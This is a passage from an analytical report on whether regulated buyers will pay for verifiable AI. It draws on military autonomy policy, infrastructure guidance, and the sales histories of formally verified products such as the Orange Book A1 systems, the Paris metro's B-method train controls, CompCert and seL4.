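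Verification in this sense doesn't have to include a mathematical proof. The directive requires "sufficient confidence", which a developer can get from tests, simulations and inspections. But some of the requirements would suit a proof. Engineers can specify the boundary of a permitted area precisely, and ordinary software can block fire at anything outside it. Engineers can't define an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender as precisely.

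Realistic tests are expensive, which is another reason to want proofs. A developer would need about 3,000 successful trials to show that fewer than one attack in 1,000 goes wrong, by the same arithmetic that Lonkar used for a bank. If each live trial cost $1 million, the trials would cost $3 billion. Simulated trials are far cheaper, but like proofs, they depend on a model of the battlefield.

Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review, which could make the 30-day target hard to meet for a weapon that relied on a frontier model. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. It doesn't apply at all to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems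 that aren't weapons, such as GenAI.mil.

It isn't clear how much the senior review affects what the military buys. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version of the directive clarified the process but put no major new limits on developing such weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a design that is easier to verify gets approved faster.

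The rules are also changing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster and to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That same month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about the update and asked how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing and verification.

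Congress could push the other way. The defence act for 2026 already has a section on notification when the department waives the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A Senate committee has since approved more detailed rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain. If these rules did create a market for verifiable weapons, the demand would come from a legal requirement.

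### Research on assured AI

The Pentagon pays for research on AI designs whose reliability can be assured. In 2022 its research agency, DARPA, launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme to build neurosymbolic systems that people can trust. DARPA planned to test the approach with an autonomous system that would survey a crowded city, identify friendly, hostile and neutral parties, and work out which routes were safe.

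So far ANSR's visible results are mostly research papers and prototypes. One is Ctrl-G, which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles built partly with the programme's money. Ctrl-G steers a language model so that the final text is certain to obey a given rule, such as "include these three names". The language model generates one word (or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next word, a smaller statistical model estimates how likely the finished text is to satisfy the rule, and Ctrl-G uses these estimates to guide the choice. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the text is true. Because Ctrl-G works on language models, some research on assured AI has gone into controlling the technology that assured AI might have replaced.

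There seems to be no public record of an armed service buying a system that came out of ANSR. This is weak evidence about demand, because military research often takes many years to reach a product and some purchases are secret. But none of the seven priority projects in Hegseth's strategy is for assured or formally verified AI. One is for agents that support battle planning, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy also has classified annexes, which might contain something different.

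### Language models at infrastructure operators

Power and water companies also use language models for documents. In November 2024 the Californian utility PG&E announced that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would install Neutron Enterprise, a product of the startup Atomic Canyon. The software uses generative AI to help staff search the plant's many technical and regulatory documents. It runs on computers at the site and doesn't operate the reactor. If it finds the wrong maintenance procedure, an engineer can open the original document and notice the mistake, though the experiments with doctors suggest that a busy engineer might not.

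Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam's gates or a factory's boilers. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries published advice for companies that want to use AI in these systems. The agencies included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The table follows the layers of a plant described in that advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

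| Layer | Examples | Established or possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves | Supply data to train predictive models |
| Local controllers | Small industrial computers | Run simple predictive models that spot unusual readings |
| Supervision of a process or site | Control-room screens, maintenance systems | Predict faults and advise operators |
| Business networks | Office computers | Use language models and agents to improve business processes |

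The agencies write that AI systems "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By "safety" they mean physical safety, not cybersecurity. They give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and hallucinations could give operators false information.

This is advice, and companies can legally ignore it. It also doesn't rule out language models that summarise maintenance records or suggest what an operator might check next. The phrase "AI such as LLMs" could include other kinds of AI. A seller of verifiable AI could argue that the reasons for the advice don't apply to a system with proven limits, but the agencies don't make an exception for one.

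They do encourage operators to look for interpretable models where possible, which gives some support to assurable designs. However, they think it is an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are good enough for operational technology. They also advise companies to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before trying something more complicated. A new verifiable controller is also complicated, so this advice could count against it as well as against a language model.

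CISA and its partners give a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company would count the project a success if it cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it wants few false alarms. It can measure all of this without knowing how the model works. If a prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, which is expensive but unlikely to hurt anyone.

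### What runs the equipment now

Other systems already do most of the work that a language model isn't allowed to do. Much of the automation in a plant runs on small industrial computers. Engineers often program these in ladder logic, a set of simple rules such as "if the tank is full, close the valve". A separate safety system shuts the equipment down if a reading becomes dangerous.

A nuclear reactor, for example, might have four pressure sensors and a rule that shuts it down when any two readings are too high. Each reading is either too high or not, so there are only 16 combinations, and an engineer can check them all by hand. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real rise in pressure, and the misses are independent, the shutdown fails only when at least three sensors miss it:

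4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about four failures in a million. The real risk may be higher, because a single cause, such as bad maintenance, can affect several sensors at once. The rule uses no neural network, and a proof about it would be almost trivial.

Grid operators also use optimisation software to decide which power stations should run. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts. Station A can supply up to 100 at $30 per megawatt-hour, and station B can supply the rest at $50, but the power line from A can carry only 80. The cheapest plan takes 80 from A and 70 from B and costs $5,900 an hour. The software can prove that no cheaper plan stays within the limits, because moving another megawatt to A would overload the line. The same principle applies to real grids, which have thousands of such limits.

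Human operators deal with situations that nobody programmed for, such as a storm that brings down several power lines at once. They make mistakes, and nobody can prove how they will behave, but companies and regulators have long experience of training and licensing them.

So an operator whose control room has no language model won't necessarily buy new AI that can be verified. Its existing software may be just as easy to verify and is already paid for. A company selling a new controller has to show that it is better than this software, and showing that it is safer than ChatGPT doesn't do that.

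### Where a new controller could win

A new controller would have the best chance where the old methods work poorly. Grid balancing, which ARIA chose for its projects, is a good candidate because optimising a grid becomes harder as millions of home batteries and electric cars connect to it.

Suppose a regional grid operator spends $50 million a year on balancing and a new controller would save 1% of that, or $500,000. If a major blackout costs $1 billion, an extra 1-in-2,000 chance of one each year cancels the saving. To rule out a risk that large with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 6,000 years of operation without a blackout. No trial can run that long, so a good proof would be very valuable.

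The old software hasn't passed such a test either. If 100 operators had each used it for 30 years, their combined experience would be only 3,000 years. But the operator's managers and supervisor already accept the old software, and they may be blamed more for a blackout that follows a change than for one that doesn't. The agencies also note that existing AI standards are mostly for office computing, so the seller may not have an accepted way to certify its product.

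An operator may also have to keep the old system. CISA and its partners recommend having a way to return to traditional automation or manual control whenever AI performs badly. That means paying to maintain both systems and to keep staff in practice with the old one. If this cost more than $500,000 a year, the operator in the example would lose money on the controller even if it never made a mistake.

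A reliable fallback also makes it less important to verify the AI itself. In 2018 Google let a neural network control the cooling of some of its data centres. Every five minutes the network chose new settings, and ordinary control software applied them only after checking them against the operators' limits. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The network was opaque, but a bad choice within those limits would mainly waste electricity. A power company with a good safety system could buy an opaque controller for the same reason. A proof about the AI itself would be more valuable where simple limits can't prevent the damage, such as on a grid where a series of individually permitted actions can together cause a blackout.

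## How verifiable products have sold, before and since language models

Companies have sold formally verified software since the 1980s, so there is a long record of how demanding buyers respond to it. US government agencies asked for verified operating systems, then mostly bought ordinary ones. Metro operators have relied on verified train controls for more than 25 years. Companies that sell verifiable AI have a much shorter record.

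### The Orange Book's top grade

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer without anyone reading files above their clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a 1972 report that estimated the lack of such computers cost $100 million a year. A buyer with an estimated loss that large looks like an ideal customer for verified software.

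In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems. The table shows how many evaluations products completed at each grade, based on Lipner's figures. Some products went through several evaluations.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can read their files | 33 |
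| B1 | The system labels files by classification and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | A stricter design, based on a formal model of the security policy | 11 |
| A1 | Proof that the design follows the policy | 4 |

To earn an A1 grade, a company had to write a mathematical model of the security policy, which might forbid programs from copying secret data into files that uncleared people can read. It also had to write a formal specification of the system's design and use an approved verification tool to show that the design obeyed the model. It didn't have to prove that the finished code matched the design. Early drafts included a higher grade, A2, that required this proof, but the government dropped it because such proofs were too difficult for programs of that size.

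### Why Digital cancelled its security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, began work in 1981 on an A1 security kernel for its VAX computers. A security kernel is a small core program that controls all access to data. Digital had a working prototype by 1984 and started full tests with outside users in late 1989. It cancelled the product in 1990 because Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that the market was too small.

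Several of the product's problems had little to do with whether buyers valued proof. US export rules would have blocked many foreign sales, even to NATO allies. The kernel ran on a VAX model that was slow and expensive by 1989, and it didn't support Ethernet, the standard office network. It was also designed for many people sharing one machine, when customers were moving to individual workstations. But proof and evaluation took years, which made it hard for any A1 product to keep up with such changes.

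Honeywell's experience is better evidence of demand for the proof itself. Its SCOMP system was the first to earn an A1 grade, but the original version sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5% larger than for a B3 system, which had to meet many of the same security requirements but didn't need a formal proof of its design. The company therefore dropped its formal work.

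LOCK, another system designed to exceed the A1 requirements, did little better. LOCK's developers deployed a couple of dozen systems in military command centres, according to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*.

### What agencies bought instead

Agencies mostly bought ordinary commercial operating systems with a C2 grade. Some asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Agencies could easily comply because most vendors put their standard products through a C2 evaluation anyway.

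Systems at the higher grades also had to enforce a policy that many people found impractical. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, in which a system built on the Orange Book's security model was almost unusable. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about military classifications, so a proof that a system enforced those classifications was of little value to them.

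Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. He had cancelled one of those products himself and might be expected to blame the market, but Honeywell independently reached the same conclusion. The government had set a standard for proof without requiring its agencies to buy products that met it.

### The Paris metro and the B method

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, made a supplier use proof. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, explains that RATP's first software-based train control system had passed validation when trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then used proofs, without special tools, to help find and fix safety bugs that tests had missed.

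RATP chose the B method for line 14, its first fully driverless line. An engineer using B first uses set theory and logic to describe what the software must do, such as keep two trains out of the same section of track. The engineer then rewrites this description in more detail, several times if necessary, until a program can translate it into code. At each stage, a software tool lists the mathematical statements that must be true for the new version to satisfy the previous one, and either the tool or a person has to prove them.

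Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, give figures for a typical automatic train protection program, whose main job is to apply the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. Verifying the program requires proving about 23,000 statements. A software tool proves 83% of them automatically, which leaves roughly 3,900 for people. The project also includes 110,000 lines of handwritten code that the engineers don't have to verify because its functions don't affect safety.

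RATP helped pay for the tool and also required its use. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021) describes a five-year, €3 million programme to strengthen an existing prototype, in which RATP, the transport research institute INRETS and the French national railway took part. In 1995 RATP required Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, to use B for line 14's train protection. The line opened in 1998, and by 2016 its software had never needed changing. CLEARSY, which distributes the tool, acknowledges in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that it would not exist without RATP.

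### What happened when RATP could no longer require B

In the early 2000s Alstom and Siemens were the only signalling suppliers that used B. European procurement rules required fair competition, so RATP couldn't insist on B in new contracts and instead asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity". The European standard for railway software highly recommended formal methods for the most critical functions but also allowed companies to rely on tests. Some suppliers then chose methods that generate code and check it automatically but don't prove that it is safe.

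RATP still wanted proofs, so it gave two of those suppliers a proof tool. From 2010 it also verified suppliers' finished software itself. According to Bonvoisin, every time RATP did this, it found unsafe bugs that validation had missed. The first use cost about as much as conventional checks, but later changes were much cheaper to verify, and replacing tests with proofs cut the validation workload by roughly 25%. Bonvoisin works for RATP, so this account comes from a customer rather than a vendor.

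RATP is therefore good evidence that an infrastructure operator may pay for proof when no law requires it. But some of its suppliers didn't provide proof voluntarily, even though they knew RATP wanted it.

The technology has spread well beyond Paris. Siemens has adapted line 14's product for many other lines (Leuschel 2024, *Programming in B*). Lecomte and colleagues report that Alstom's B-based system equips more than 100 metros and has 25% of the market for radio-based train control. Even if only those 100 metros shared the tool's €3 million cost, each would pay about €30,000, not counting the cost of the engineers who use it.

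These sales don't show that each city paid extra for a proof. A city buys a complete train control system, and it may choose Alstom for its price or because its system lets more trains run per hour. Alstom can also reuse its proven models, so it may use B just because that makes the next product easier to build.

Lecomte and his co-authors work for CLEARSY, which sells formal methods, but they write that industry isn't particularly interested in such methods unless standards or customers require them, or they make a process about ten times faster. One of CLEARSY's products was fast enough. Metro companies used to spend more than six months manually checking around 100,000 items of data, such as the positions of signals, against 1,000 rules. A computer can do this in minutes once the rules are written in formal language. Customers wanted both the time saved and the more reliable result.

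### Why Airbus had a use for CompCert

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a chip. An ordinary compiler can introduce an error into a correct program. Xavier Leroy, of the French public research institute Inria, proved that CompCert's output does what the original code requires. The compiler and its proof took three person-years, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Because Inria is a public institute, public money paid for much of the development. Companies that use CompCert commercially buy a licence.

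Airbus had a commercial reason to be interested in CompCert. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) report in *Software is Infrastructure* that CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%. Worst-case running time, the longest a program can take, matters because flight software has to respond in time.

Aircraft makers may turn off a compiler's optimizations, which rearrange code to make it faster, because they make it harder to show that the compiled code still matches the original. Fisher and colleagues found that code from CompCert ran about twice as fast as code that GCC, a popular free compiler, produced with its optimizations off, but 12% slower than code from GCC at a common higher setting. An aircraft maker that turns optimizations off could therefore gain speed by buying CompCert, while a phone game maker that leaves them on would lose speed.

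So the proof made the product better for Airbus as well as safer, partly because aviation's certification rules made the ordinary alternative less attractive. No public sales figures for CompCert seem to exist, but its known industrial uses are specialised, such as control software for emergency generators at nuclear plants, so the market is probably small.

Outside tests also supported CompCert's proof. In 2011 researchers reported 325 bugs that they had found in various C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. A few were in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover or in its assumptions about the hardware. In about six years of computer time, the researchers found no case in which CompCert's verified part produced wrong code.

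### seL4 and DARPA's hackers

Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, of which 11 went on the proof itself and nine on improving the tools. Designing and writing the kernel took only two more. The researchers worked at NICTA, an Australian research centre with government funding, and released the result free of charge.

DARPA tested seL4 and other verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks to attack several vehicles, with full access to their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

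Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software using about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They had to leave out some of its functions, including part of its satellite navigation. The red team had another six weeks and couldn't break in.

In the next round, the researchers added unverified camera software to the quadcopter and used seL4 to separate it from the critical functions. They gave the red team complete control of the camera's compartment. The team destroyed the camera software in flight but couldn't escape the compartment or affect the flight controls. They also failed to break out on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

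These results are strong because the attackers knew the design and didn't work for its builders. The tests excluded physical tampering and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The results show that proof works but don't measure demand for it. DARPA paid for the work and hoped that military agencies would then require proofs in their contracts, so that companies would learn the skills and use them for civilian products such as pacemakers. Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them.

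seL4's relatives have sold very well without a proof. Heiser and Elphinstone, who helped to create seL4, write that companies have deployed commercial versions of L4, the family of kernels it belongs to, on a large scale. One of these, OKL4, was in more than a billion mobile devices by 2012. It was on the market before anyone had finished verifying seL4, so phone makers didn't reject a proven kernel in its favour. But they evidently didn't think a proof was necessary.

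seL4 itself has found commercial users, including the Chinese carmaker NIO. Because the kernel is free, its use shows that some companies want it but not how much they would pay for the proof. Public funding has also been unreliable. In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian science agency that had taken over NICTA's work, stopped supporting the team that created seL4.

### Companies that sell verifiable AI now

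Elemental Cognition, Imandra, UnlikelyAI, AUI and Logical Intelligence all offer something more verifiable than a language model on its own. The table covers what they had made public by early 2026.

| Company | What it sells | Named users | Where language models come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental Cognition | Planning under complicated rules | The oneworld airline alliance | They interpret requests and explain answers |
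| Imandra | Proofs about software, including trading systems | Goldman Sachs, the trading venue OneChronos | None in the reasoning engine, but newer products connect it to them |
| UnlikelyAI | Decisions based on explicit rules | SBS Insurance Services | They help turn text into a form that the rules can use |
| AUI | Customer service agents that follow a company's rules | None; large companies were testing it | They read and write the text |
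| Logical Intelligence | A model for problems with strict constraints | None when it introduced the model | None in the model itself, but the company expects language models to handle conversation |

So most of these products aren't substitutes for language models. Three of them use language models to handle text, and the makers of the other two combine them with language models or plan to. Any product that relies on a language model to read text can misread it, as Amazon's checks can.

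Elemental Cognition's work for oneworld is one of the clearest examples of a verifiable product in use. A round-the-world fare has rules about the number of stops and the direction of travel, and the company's reasoning engine checks each itinerary against them. A language model alone might propose a trip that no airline could ticket. The sale shows that a customer wanted correct answers to a complicated problem, but an invalid itinerary is inconvenient rather than dangerous, so it doesn't show that regulated buyers will pay to avoid a disaster.

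Imandra's customers are the most relevant because they are banks and trading venues, which answer to financial regulators. But it mainly sells them proofs about conventional software. Its business began before ChatGPT, so it was not created as an alternative to language models, and it may benefit as they produce more code that needs verifying.

The other companies' public record consists mostly of investment and their own claims. UnlikelyAI raised $20 million in 2023. AUI raised $20 million in late 2025, which brought its total to nearly $60 million. The 2025 investment converts into shares later, at a valuation of at most $750 million, so nobody has necessarily paid that price. Investors may also expect a market that never appears, as Digital did.

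The tests are similarly limited. AUI has reported much better results than language models on a public set of customer service tasks, but it ran the comparison itself. Logical Intelligence showed its model beating language models at sudoku, but the rules of sudoku fit in a few sentences and never change, and ordinary software has solved the puzzles almost instantly for decades. The result is little evidence that the model could handle a grid operator's work, where writing down the rules is much of the job.

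There seem to be no published revenue figures for these companies' verifiable products, and no independent trials at a bank or hospital that compare one of these products with a good language model and a checking layer. This is only weak evidence that demand is low, because banks often keep their purchases secret and some of the companies are very young. But it does not support the claim that regulated buyers are already switching.

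### Where proof has paid

The successful products do narrow jobs. A train protection program has to stop a train in time, and a compiler has to preserve the meaning of a program. Their specifications also stay much the same for decades, so companies can spread the cost of a proof over many sales. The VAX kernel had a much broader job, and the computers around it changed while Digital was still working on it.

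In these markets, a wrong signal or a fault in flight software can also kill hundreds of people. That danger alone doesn't explain why verified products sold, because leaked military secrets can also do great harm, and agencies still bought C2 systems. In railways and aviation, proof also helped companies do work that was already required for approval. RATP replaced tests with proofs, and CompCert offered Airbus faster code that Airbus could still justify to a certification authority. An A1 grade brought fewer practical benefits, because agencies could comply with the rules by buying something cheaper.

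A large, expert customer also helped. RATP understood formal methods well enough to pay for a tool, require its use and later apply it to other companies' software, which few hospitals could do.

AI should make some of these conditions easier to meet. If language models can write proofs in weeks, vendors won't have to wait years for them and then sell outdated products. But faster proofs would not have changed Honeywell's estimate that a proof would add at most 5% to its market, because that estimate depended on how many customers wanted one.

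The comparison with AI is also limited, because each of these verified products did the same job as its competitor, so the buyer could have the proof without giving up any function. Line 14 could have used train controls that engineers had only tested, and Airbus could have used another compiler. A hospital that wants software to answer patients' messages doesn't have that choice, because no verifiable product can do the whole job. The history of verified software is therefore a reasonable guide to products such as grid controllers and payment systems, but it probably makes verifiable AI look too promising for work that depends on ordinary language.
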